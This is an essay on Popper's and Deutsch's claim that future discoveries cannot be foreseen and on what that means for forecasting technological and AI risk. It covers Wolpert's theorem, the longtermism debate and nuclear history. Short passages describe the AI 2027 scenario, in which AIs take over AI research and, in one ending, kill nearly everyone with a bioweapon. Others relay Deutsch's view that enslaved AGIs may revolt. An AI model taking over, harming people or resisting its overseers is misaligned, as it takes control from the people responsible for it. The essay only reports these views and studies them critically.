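# Does the unpredictability of future knowledge limit the forecasting and regulation of technological risk?

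## What is the dispute about?

Karl Popper (1902–94), a philosopher of science, argued that nobody can foretell the course of history because it depends on future discoveries, and nobody can know today what those will be. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has since used this argument against forecasts of technological catastrophe and policies based on them. Critics answer that people can foresee a good deal about technology without knowing its details, and that ignorance about a new technology is a reason for caution.

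Deutsch's usual illustration is somebody in 1900 who tries to forecast how the world will produce its energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew how to draw useful power from it, so the forecaster could not have allowed for nuclear power stations. In Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview, Deutsch imagines that the forecaster had somehow been told that nuclear energy was coming. The forecaster might then have reasoned that the world would need much less fossil fuel by mid-century, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the air and there would be no global warming. This forecast would also have failed, because it left out an environmental movement that stigmatised nuclear power. To avoid that error, the forecaster would have had to know how people's political and moral ideas would change, as well as the physics.

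Physicists in 1900 did already know that radioactive matter held a lot of energy, as Deutsch granted when he retold the story in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. But they had no reason to suspect that the uranium atom could meet the world's demand for electricity. A careful forecaster could have listed "some use of radioactivity" as a possibility without being able to say anything about reactors, their cost or their opponents.

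Deutsch draws three claims from this way of thinking, and it helps to set them apart at the start:

- Nobody can anticipate knowledge that nobody has yet created.
- Nobody can therefore forecast a danger that depends on such knowledge, or give it a probability.
- Only agents that can create knowledge themselves pose a threat of a distinct kind.

Of Deutsch's claims, the ban on probabilities affects policy most. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), as quoted in Zender's reading notes, he writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Walker asked Deutsch whether people should use such estimates to decide which dangers to tackle. Deutsch answered "absolutely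 not", with an exception for cases like asteroids from the asteroid belt, where the odds come from a good explanation.

The claim about agents comes from a different use of the 1900 example, in which engineers build a machine to solve the problem of electricity and, for safety, limit what it can think about. If the limits exclude uranium, the machine will never discover nuclear power. Deutsch concludes that a machine cannot be both creative and obedient. He reserves the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a machine with this open-ended creativity and regards it as a person with rights. He thinks the most plausible AI catastrophe is a revolt by enslaved AGIs. AI without that creativity worries him far less. He compares making it safe to setting a safety standard for driverless cars, which will no doubt kill some people.

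### The terms

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as true belief held on good grounds. Popper required neither belief nor good grounds. For him and for Deutsch, knowledge is information that solves a problem and has survived criticism, though it remains conjectural and can contain errors. A table of logarithms, one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is knowledge in this sense even if it sits in a library book that no one ever opens.

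Explanatory knowledge is an account of what exists, how it works and why. Deutsch admires an example in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written around 1870, when nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land, and that since the far south has many more icebergs than the far north, there must be a southern continent. A whaling captain's rule of thumb about where the ice begins might have been quite reliable, but nobody could have used it to work out what lay at the Pole. Physics Today's review of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* describes the mark of a good explanation, in his sense, as a kind of fragility, meaning that the explanation stops working if a part is changed. Verne's argument has this fragility, because without the land his icebergs would have no source.

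Deutsch uses "prediction" to mean a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, such as where Mars will be next year. Even this is a conjecture, since it would fail if people learnt how to move the planet and wanted to. But we can also explain why that would take an extreme change in the human condition.

Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prophecy if it would require knowledge that nobody has yet created. The physicist Albert Michelson made one in 1894, when he declared that physicists had found all the more important fundamental laws and that new discoveries were very unlikely ever to supplant them. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon supplanted them. The Times Higher Education review *The Beginning of Infinity* traces this kind of prophecy to an inability to imagine future knowledge. Optimistic claims can be prophecies too, and Deutsch applies this standard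 to himself. Walker reminded him of a passage in his book about humans achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch could not recall the wording, but said that if he had promised a solution within a set time, that was a prophecy and he should not have written it.

A conditional prediction has the form "if X happens, Y will happen". One example is "if greenhouse gases keep accumulating, the Earth will warm". A person can assert this without having an opinion on whether governments will let the gases accumulate.

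An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The second category includes outcomes that people survive. One example that the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include is a totalitarian world government that uses AI-controlled police and armies to suppress humanity, according to a critique of their work by Vaden Masrani (2020), then a graduate student in machine learning.

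### From laws of history to AI 2027

Popper first published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945. Historicism was his name for the view that social science should predict the course of history from its laws or trends. He later thought the articles had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and in the preface to the book version (Popper, 1957) he offered what he regarded as a refutation. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict history. He dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny".

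Popper's main example was Marxism. In an interview that Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper describes a trap in which he was himself caught for a time. The reasoning was that if socialism is bound to come, anyone who resists it shares the blame for the violence and deaths that the resistance causes, and everyone who understands this has a duty to help it along. Marx's defenders have disputed Popper's portrait of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not hold many of the historicist tenets Popper listed and did not confuse trends with laws.

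Popper also limited his result in a way that later users of the argument do not always repeat. He allowed conditional predictions, such as those economists use to test their theories. And he held that historical developments are unpredictable only *to the extent that* the growth of knowledge may influence them. How far it may do so in a given case, such as the climate or an engineered virus, is a factual question that logic cannot settle.

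Popper had criticised prophets who promised a better world, whereas Deutsch, in 2011, mainly criticised people who predicted a worse one. In a chapter that circulates online as *The Principle of Optimism*, he writes of a "Malthusian prophetic fallacy" in arguments about overpopulation. He argues that anyone can calculate what each additional person will need to live at today's standard, but nobody can calculate what that person will contribute to solving the resulting problems, so the calculations leave out the solutions. He also attacks the precautionary principle, which he defines as avoiding everything not known to be safe and calls "blind pessimism". His glossary also defines blind optimism as proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen. By his own definitions, then, his argument does not justify assuming that a new technology is harmless.

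The dispute over longtermism brought these ideas to people who use long-range forecasts to decide where to give money and which careers to choose. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and Greaves and MacAskill had defended a strong version in which effects within the first hundred or even thousand years serve as little more than tie-breakers. Masrani criticized this strong version in December 2020 and announced his critique in *A case against strong longtermism*, posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and calculation to do good. He wrote that a person living in 1200 could not have given even a low probability to the invention of the internet, because they could not have conceived of it. Ben Chugg, his co-host on the podcast *Increments*, followed with a second critique on 26 December.

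Masrani's critique drew many replies. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held that forecasting misaligned AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree, and Masrani wrote his later post largely to answer him. In *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, the forum writer MichaelA (2021) went through the critique point by point and called Greaves and MacAskill's paper very useful, though flawed in a few ways.

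The most concrete target of this argument is "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project. It describes events month by month, with accompanying numerical forecasts. AI systems come close to automating all coding early in 2027, then take over AI research, and within about a year reach superintelligence, meaning that they far outdo the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to share human aims. Chugg and Masrani responded in *Disbelieving AI 2027*, an episode of Increments whose topics include "the pitfalls of reasoning from trends". Masrani had already objected to longtermists that trends, unlike laws of nature, can stop. For a follower of Popper, the scenario is an especially plain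 case of prophecy, because its whole plot depends on research results that nobody had when it was written.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the story, explained the group's aims in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and they knew that many of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. For the large matters, such as the date and whether the AIs would be misaligned, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had 2027 as his median estimate when the work began, but his median was somewhat later by the time of publication. This answers the complaint that the story is too specific. It does not answer the Popperian complaint about the large matters, which is over whether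 anyone can give odds at all on when researchers, human or artificial, will make new discoveries.

### Who accepts which claim

Deutsch holds all three of the claims set out above. Masrani holds that nobody can anticipate undiscovered knowledge and that long-range forecasts about the human species are therefore worthless, but he accepts modest predictions and some extrapolations of trends. Even Popper's followers disagree about how much can be predicted. Masrani's *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* uses Javier Milei's election in Argentina as a test case. Masrani proposes waiting four years and comparing the results of Milei's policies with the expected results, as Popper recommended, but Brett Hall, another admirer of Deutsch, doubts that there can be any expected results.

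Someone can accept that undiscovered knowledge can't be anticipated and still assign probabilities to dangers. Daniel allows that Popper may be right in some technical sense of "predict", but points out that social, economic and technological developments are all unpredictable in that sense, and nobody concludes that we should do nothing about the climate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, Deutsch's partner in the public dialogue, expects that people will discover many of the harms of AI only after they have built the systems. He still thinks that putting a number on one's confidence can be a useful discipline, and that the number becomes arbitrary only under "spectacular ignorance". Someone can also distrust forecasts of runaway AI without relying on Popper's argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become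 vastly more intelligent than people, because he thinks it depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

The unpredictability of knowledge also does not imply that knowledge-creating agents have a special status. Even if nobody can describe the inventions of the next century, some of them may be mindless and still ruinous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Such a technology need not involve an artificial person. Pinker finds the concept of AGI incoherent and sees no reason why a capable machine should want its freedom, since a system's goals are separate from its ability to solve problems.

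Deutsch's claims are also in some tension with each other. His claim that only persons can pose a distinct kind of threat is itself about technologies that nobody has invented. He can reply that it follows from an explanation of what computers and minds are, which would make it a prediction in his sense and not a prophecy. But anyone who forecasts a danger and can explain how it would come about can then make the same defence, so the dispute becomes about whether the explanation is good.

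## Can it be proved that future knowledge is unpredictable?

Popper thought it could, for what he called "strictly logical reasons". He gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* as five statements, which Masrani quotes and which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
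3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no science of historical development that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

Popper expected everyone to accept that knowledge influences history, even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions. He derived the last three statements from the earlier ones. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, which Popper called the decisive step.

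Popper supported this claim with two arguments that are easy to confuse. The short one is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing, but according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* he accepted that it was not a logical proof. He offered the long argument as the proof. It concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper published early arguments of this kind in 1950 and the full version in 1982, in *The Open Universe*.

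### The short argument

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then sees that the prediction has failed, because the speaker has just invented the wheel. MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that describing a radically new idea amounts to inventing it.

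In *The Open Universe*, Popper considered whether a forecaster could get around this by predicting a new theory without understanding it. The forecaster would predict the shapes of the letters that a future scientist will write, then work out what effects those marks will have. But anyone who knew the shapes could copy them out today, and there would then be no reason for the text's effects to occur only later.

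Both examples assume that the prediction fully describes the new idea. David Gordon notes in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. They could describe what it would do in words they already had. Even MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

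In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) goes further than MacIntyre by arguing that people today cannot even list the questions that future scientists will ask. Each answer raises new questions, often in terms that did not exist before, and Rescher thinks nobody could have posed most of today's scientific questions a generation ago. Aristotle, for example, could not have understood modern genetics without first learning the science from the basics.

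Sometimes a new question arises by accident. While studying chicken cholera, Louis Pasteur mistakenly inoculated some chickens with a weak culture. They fell ill but recovered, and when he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. Pasteur then dropped what he had been doing to pursue this finding.

Rescher also contrasts undiscovered knowledge with undiscovered oil. We can estimate how much oil remains because we know the size of the earth and can work out the proportion of found to unfound oil. Nobody knows how much there is to discover in science, so nobody can say what share scientists have already discovered.

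Yet Rescher's conclusion is milder than Popper's. He sees no inherent problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery, but thinks we cannot know its nature in advance. He argues that the more detailed a forecast is, the less secure it is. For example, someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet high can be quite sure that the height is within 5 feet of that, virtually certain that it is within 10, and completely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, we can be confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but this tells us very little. Someone worried about a technology needs a forecast that is secure enough to rely on and detailed enough to act on. MacIntyre's wheel example does not rule out such a forecast, because it concerns a prediction of the most detailed kind.

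### Is the short argument true only by definition?

Gordon, a libertarian philosopher, has a more direct objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. By definition, nobody has any of it now, but this does not prove that there will be any. Gordon imagines a professor who sets a multiple-choice exam and tells the class that they won't know some of the answers, because nobody can know the right answer to a question without knowing the right answer to it. That reason is a tautology, and the class might still get everything right. Similarly, if somebody today correctly predicts something that scientists will accept in 2050, it does not count as future knowledge under Popper's definition.

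The objection is sound as far as it goes, but Popper's sentence is conditional on there being such a thing as growing human knowledge. He may never have intended to prove by logic that knowledge will grow. But then the argument needs a further premise, that people will discover important things nobody has anticipated. Gordon would bet on this too, as would almost everybody, given how much of today's knowledge took earlier people by surprise. But the premise comes from experience, and experience varies from one field to another. Anyone who uses the argument against a particular forecast should therefore be able to say why a surprise is likely in that field.

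Gordon adds that even a sound version of the argument would allow us to know some things about the future. A Marxist could accept that most of history is unforeseeable and still hold that capitalism is doomed. Gordon mentions an obvious Popperian reply but leaves readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably the reply is that an unforeseen discovery might rescue capitalism. It might, but an unforeseen discovery might also end people's need for food, and nobody thinks this makes an estimate of next year's demand for wheat a prophecy. The same is true of Deutsch's own example of Mars, so evidently even he doesn't think the bare possibility of interference is enough to make a forecast a prophecy. There has to be some reason to expect that new knowledge will affect what is being forecast.

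Philosophers were debating the logic of Popper's argument long before Gordon. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and he returned to the subject in a 1985 chapter on good and bad arguments against historicism. In *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004), Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper against some of the critics but also held that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism, the view it is meant to refute. The historicism may come from Popper's first statement, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. To say anything about the future, he has to assume that people will keep making discoveries and that those discoveries will keep mattering. Most people would accept this modest general claim about where history is going, but it is not a truth of logic.

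How much Popper's conclusion damages social science depends on what one expects of a science. Alexander Rosenberg, in his 1993 work on scientific innovation and the limits of social prediction, agrees with the logical positivists that additions to scientific knowledge must pass predictive tests. By that standard, a social science that could make no predictions wherever innovation matters would have a weak claim to being a science. Popper's solution was to allow conditional predictions.

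### The long proof

In *The Open Universe*, Popper argued against the idea of a predictor far more powerful than an ordinary forecaster. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intellect and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's book for the London Review of Books in 1983, remembered finding Laplace's idea completely persuasive when he was about sixteen.

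Popper wanted to show that Laplace's conclusion did not follow from science, even if Newton's physics were entirely correct. One of his reasons concerns measurement. A tiny difference in the starting conditions can lead to an enormous difference in the result, so a forecaster who wants a certain accuracy cannot always work out how accurately to measure the present. Another concerns the predictor itself, which is part of the world that it has to predict. This is where the proof about self-prediction comes in. It goes roughly like this:

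1. Suppose that a machine knows every law of nature and never makes a mistake in its calculations. At noon it sets out to predict its own state at one o'clock, including everything that it will have printed by then.
2. Every scientific prediction begins with a description of the starting conditions. Here the machine has to describe itself at noon, and writing the description takes time.
3. The machine's state at one o'clock will include the results of all this work. The prediction therefore has to cover the description of the starting conditions and every step that the machine has taken since.
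4. Whatever the machine prints adds to what it has to describe, so it can never complete the description ahead of time.
5. By the time the account of one o'clock is complete, one o'clock has come, and the machine has produced a report instead of a prediction.

Masrani notes that Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. In 1936 Turing had shown that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof also applies a supposed predictor to itself.

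Popper then extended the result from one predictor to many. The proof applies to predictors of any complexity, so a group of scientists who exchange their results, together with their computers, counts as one large predictor and cannot predict its own future results either. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. He needed this extension to apply a result about calculating machines to history. Without it, a critic could say that even if a chemist cannot foresee her own discoveries, her colleagues might.

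The remaining case is one person predicting another's ideas. Popper thought that a reliable predictor would need much of the other person's knowledge, including anything that might turn out to be relevant, and that this would take superhuman powers. People may also change their minds when they hear the prediction. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose fate came about because of a prophecy. The forecaster could keep the prediction secret, but whether she does will depend on what she learns in the meantime, which she would also have to predict.

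These last points are weaker than the proof. It may be practically impossible to know enough about another person's mind, but it is not logically impossible. A forecaster who keeps quiet avoids the Oedipus effect, even if she could not have been certain in advance that she would keep quiet.

The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that a machine cannot completely describe its own future state before reaching it. The machine can still print "at one o'clock I will print the word seven" and then do it. A scientist who has planned her experiments for the year can often say which quantities she will have measured by December. To rule out all prediction of future results, Popper would have to show that every useful prediction needs a complete description, which his argument about the lengthening printout does not do.

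In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) make a related objection to two of the three arguments they identify in Popper's 1950 work. These two arguments are essentially that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot contain enough information about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that these are limits on a finite machine's capacity, and that an argument for unpredictability in principle should hold however powerful the machine is.

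Popper's remaining argument of 1950 uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He asks a computer to predict whether it will later be able to answer a mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. That question is undecidable for the computer, so the prediction is too. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a better predictor would respond to mathematical questions with an error message, a response it could easily predict. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his 1950 arguments were not fully convincing.

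### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a much cleaner result of the same kind. Wolpert considers earlier work on the limits of prediction "quite informal" and finds no formal meaning in some of its statements. Popper appears to be among his targets.

Wolpert begins with the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe that are consistent with the laws of physics. Each history *u* covers all of time and includes the person or machine that is making the prediction. Anything that we might ask about, such as the weather at noon, has a definite value in each history, so we can treat it as a function on *U*. An "inference device" consists of two such functions:

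- The setup function *X* gives the state in which the device starts, including the question that it is considering.
- The conclusion function *Y* gives the device's answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Both answers occur somewhere in *U*.

Let Γ be the quantity that the device is trying to find out. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that

*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ, in every history *u* where *X*(*u*) = *x*.

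For each question of the form "is it γ?", some setup of the device must guarantee a correct answer. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories, which we can read as a weather forecast.

| History | Question (*X*) | Answer (*Y*) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Will it be clear? | Yes (1) | Clear |
| *b* | Will it be cloudy? | No (−1) | Clear |
| *c* | Will it be clear? | No (−1) | Cloudy |

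The device answers correctly in all three histories, so it infers the state of the sky. The definition is very easy to meet, because the device doesn't have to understand anything and its answers can be right by accident. This makes an impossibility result stronger, because a device that fails to meet this definition would also fail to meet a stricter one.

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. To infer it, the device must have some setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "is your answer no?" The definition then requires that, in every history with this setup,

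*Y*(*u*) = 1 exactly when *Y*(*u*) = −1.

This is a contradiction, since *Y* has only one value in each history. When asked whether its answer is "no", the device is wrong if it answers "yes", because its answer is then not "no", and wrong if it answers "no", because its answer is then "no". Every device therefore has at least one function that it cannot infer.

The proof takes only a few lines but applies very widely. It would hold even in a finite, deterministic universe, and it does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It also applies to computers more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Wolpert points out that it would hold even if the computer gave its answer after the event, or had the correct future value loaded into it beforehand.

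Those last two cases make the theorem an awkward fit for Popper's argument. Wolpert's definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction, so the limit is not specific to the future. Nor does it concern the growth of knowledge. The question the device cannot answer correctly is a trick question about its own reply, and nobody would regard the answer as a discovery.

The theorem also allows that a second device may be able to infer what the first one cannot. Somebody standing next to the weather machine, for example, might be able to predict its answer to the trick question. But Laplace's intellect could not escape the limit by employing a team of assistants who cover one another's blind spots, with a supervisor to choose among them, because the whole team, including the supervisor, is also an inference device with a blind spot of its own. This is the counterpart of Popper's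 argument about a society of predictors, and here the conclusion does follow strictly.

Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot each infer the other if they are independent, meaning that setting up one never restricts how the other can be set up. One may still infer the other, but in a group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest. Scientists in a society therefore cannot all predict one another perfectly, although some may still be able to predict others.

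### Predictions that people hear about

Rummens and Cuypers give a more everyday example. A predictor has to write down whether somebody will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. The voter sees the prediction before voting and, being contrary, always chooses the other number. The predictor therefore can't write down the right number, even if it understands exactly how the voter will respond.

This doesn't require free will or creativity. A simple computer program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would be just as hard to predict. An observer outside the universe, whose predictions nobody inside it could learn, could foresee that the predictor would write 0, say, and that the voter would then choose 1. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish external predictability, which every deterministic universe has, from embedded predictability, which means that something inside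 the universe can predict all future events. The contrary voter shows that embedded predictability can fail even if every event has a cause.

Human forecasters are always inside the universe, but they can often ignore their own influence on what they predict. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone calculating Jupiter's future position. The calculation is a physical process and exerts a tiny gravitational pull, but the pull is too small to matter when predicting the orbit.

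Forecasts about research can sometimes affect the research itself. If a respected scientist predicts that a line of work will fail, others may abandon it, and the prediction may come true for that reason. But forecasters can sometimes allow for such effects if they know how people will react. Suppose that 150 students would train for a new profession if they heard no forecast, and that every two places on the published forecast put off one student. A forecast of 150 would be wrong because it would put off 75 students, but a forecast of 100 would put off only 50 and leave the 100 it predicted. The forecaster cannot make a similar adjustment for the contrary voter, who has only two options and always chooses the one that was not forecast.

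Rummens and Cuypers think that self-referring predictions generally have no solution, which seems too pessimistic for quantities like enrolment. Wolpert, by contrast, rejects an earlier claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of its subject learning about it. He says that engineers routinely refute this claim with adaptive control, in which a system adjusts to the results of its own actions. Masrani accepts that predictions can change behaviour and that this makes forecasting harder, but he does not think it makes forecasting impossible.

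### How much follows

Popper's proof and Wolpert's theorem each show that a predictor has at least one blind spot about itself. They do not show that nothing useful can be said about future knowledge. To rule out forecasting technology on these grounds, one would have to show that the blind spot covers what we want to forecast, which depends on the case.

The forecasts that matter for policy are usually made by one group of people about another. A government may want to know, for example, whether a laboratory is likely to succeed in modifying a virus. The theorem allows such a forecast, because it rules out only a society's complete prediction of its own future knowledge, and the officials are one part of a society trying to predict one thing about another part. They may well be wrong about the laboratory, but if so, it will be because they know too little about viruses or about the people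 who work there.

Popper and Wolpert also set a very high standard for prediction. Laplace's intellect was supposed to have no uncertainty, and Wolpert's devices must be guaranteed to answer correctly. Maynard Smith agrees with Popper that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". Somebody who is right nine times out of ten fails this standard but might still be worth listening to. Popper had no objection to probabilities. He thought a coin's propensity of one half to land heads is a real property of the coin, like its mass. The proof about self-prediction does not address whether undiscovered ideas have anything comparable.

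In his dispute with Brett Hall, Masrani points out that Popper's third statement is only about the future course of human history. He argues that if what people will do were unpredictable in the sense that every prediction about it must be wrong, he could reverse any such prediction and get a correct one. He also predicted that Hall would either rebut his argument or publicly change his mind. Both of them would probably learn something during the exchange, but Masrani could make his forecast without knowing what, because it did not depend on what they learned.

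The short argument is stronger where a forecast does depend on the content of the missing idea. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs well before anyone discovered nuclear fission. The physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, replied that it was highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Millikan was wrong, and Rescher uses the episode to show how badly even well-qualified people forecast science. But Soddy had identified a real danger without the discovery that would make it possible. He could not have said, however, how to build the bomb, how much material it would take, or which substances and factories a government would have to control to prevent one.

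## Which predictions about technology does the argument leave possible?

Popper accepted that people could make predictions about society. He thought social scientists should look for statements about what cannot be done, and Masrani reproduces some of his examples. Nobody can put tariffs on farm produce and lower the cost of living at the same time, nobody can have full employment without inflation, and nobody can give a person power over others without tempting that person to misuse it. Popper liked the form of these statements because one clear exception would refute them, but he made no claim about the strength of the evidence for them.

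The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* reduces Popper's distinction to two formulas. Popper accepts "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B, and rejects "A will happen". Masrani finds both kinds of prediction in the writings of Javier Milei, the economist elected president of Argentina in 2023. Milei wrote that if the government lifted its currency controls and confidence did not surge, inflation would climb to about 150 per cent in the good case and 450 per cent in the bad one. He also wrote that technological progress will bring an "economic singularity" in which scarcity gives way to abundance, but he did not say when.

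A conditional prediction needs a condition that people can check and a known reason why the result should follow from it. An "if" alone is not enough, since anybody can add "if nothing gets in the way" to a prophecy.

### What a prediction claims

Whether a prediction is possible also depends heavily on what the forecaster says will happen. In 1933, a forecaster could have made at least five kinds of claim about atomic energy.

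| The claim is about | Example | Does the argument touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a discovery | A neutron will split uranium and release more neutrons | Yes, directly |
| A function | Somebody will build a machine that draws useful power from atoms | Only if there is no good reason to think it possible |
| A date | This will happen before 1950 | Yes, if a necessary discovery is still missing |
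| A rate | The energy of particle beams will double every few years | Partly |
| A physical limit | No machine will get more energy out of an atom than the atom holds | No, though the supposed law may be wrong |

MacIntyre's example of the wheel showed that anyone who states the content of a discovery has already made it. A forecast about function avoids this problem because it describes what a future device will do without saying how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, defends such forecasts in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport because he knows his friend is trying to go there. Similarly, he can know what Garry Kasparov is trying to achieve in a chess game and expect him to achieve it without foreseeing his moves.

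But the friend already knows that there is a road to the airport, whereas researchers often don't know whether what they want is possible. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold by chemical means, which can't be done however skilled the chemist. A forecast about function therefore needs some reason to think that the thing is possible, as well as capable people who are trying to do it. In 1933 physicists knew that the nucleus held a great deal of energy, but not whether anybody could get out more than they put in.

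Dates are harder. If every necessary idea is already available, an engineer can work out a schedule. If one is missing, the date depends on when somebody will think of it. Many forecasts mix the two cases. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. (This is not AGI in Deutsch's sense.) They multiplied ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

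0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

The last factor, 0.95, is the chance that no economic depression delays the technology past 2043. They assumed a 10 per cent chance of a severe depression in twenty years and even odds that it would cause such a delay. The 0.16 is the chance that running costs fall far enough. It relies partly on the physics of transistors, which led them to expect hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years. The first factor, 0.60, is the chance that somebody invents the necessary algorithms, and their explanation for it starts with "Hard to say. No one knows how to do it".

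Popper's argument applies most clearly to this factor and to the 0.40 probability that somebody finds a way for AIs to learn faster than humans. Without these two factors the product would still be only about 1.7 per cent, but that figure also depends partly on a guess about discoveries, because the estimate of running costs depends on how much computation an unknown algorithm will need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it 80 per cent likely that the amount would be within a factor of 10,000 of what the human brain uses, in either direction.

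The argument counts against confident sceptics as much as against confident alarmists. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. If he is right, "we will not have AGI in the next 50 years" is no better, since anyone who predicts it also claims to know when people will have certain ideas.

Claims about physical limits hold up best. Because energy is conserved, no future engineer will build a perpetual motion machine. Deutsch reasons similarly about what is possible. He told Walker that he sees nothing in present biology to suggest a law that fixes a maximum human lifespan, and that the processes known to kill people are physical faults that we could undo if we knew how. This doesn't tell us whether or when anyone will cure ageing, and Deutsch allows that there may be a deep, undiscovered reason why it can't be done.

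### Rutherford, Szilard and nuclear fission

In a talk in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), *Nature* reported this on 16 September as a "timely word of warning" that such expectations were "the merest moonshine".

Rutherford had a good reason for his remark. He was discussing the new accelerator of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, which fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons cause a reaction. Those few can release more energy than they bring, but far less than it takes to accelerate all the others. Backreaction compares the method to making antimatter at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as fuel for an engine. Rutherford did not doubt that the energy was there.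 According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that somebody might release it before the world's peoples had learnt to live in peace. He was right about proton beams, but his remark sounded like a claim about every possible method.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who was living in London without a job or a laboratory, read a summary of the speech. He had recently read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, but had not thought at the time that the story might come true. According to the Nuclear Museum, he thought of the chain reaction while crossing a street.

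Physicists had known about the neutron for only a year. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard saw that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, which would cause four, then eight, and so on. After eighty doublings, the total number of reactions would be roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would need an accelerator to cause each reaction, because the chain would supply its own neutrons.

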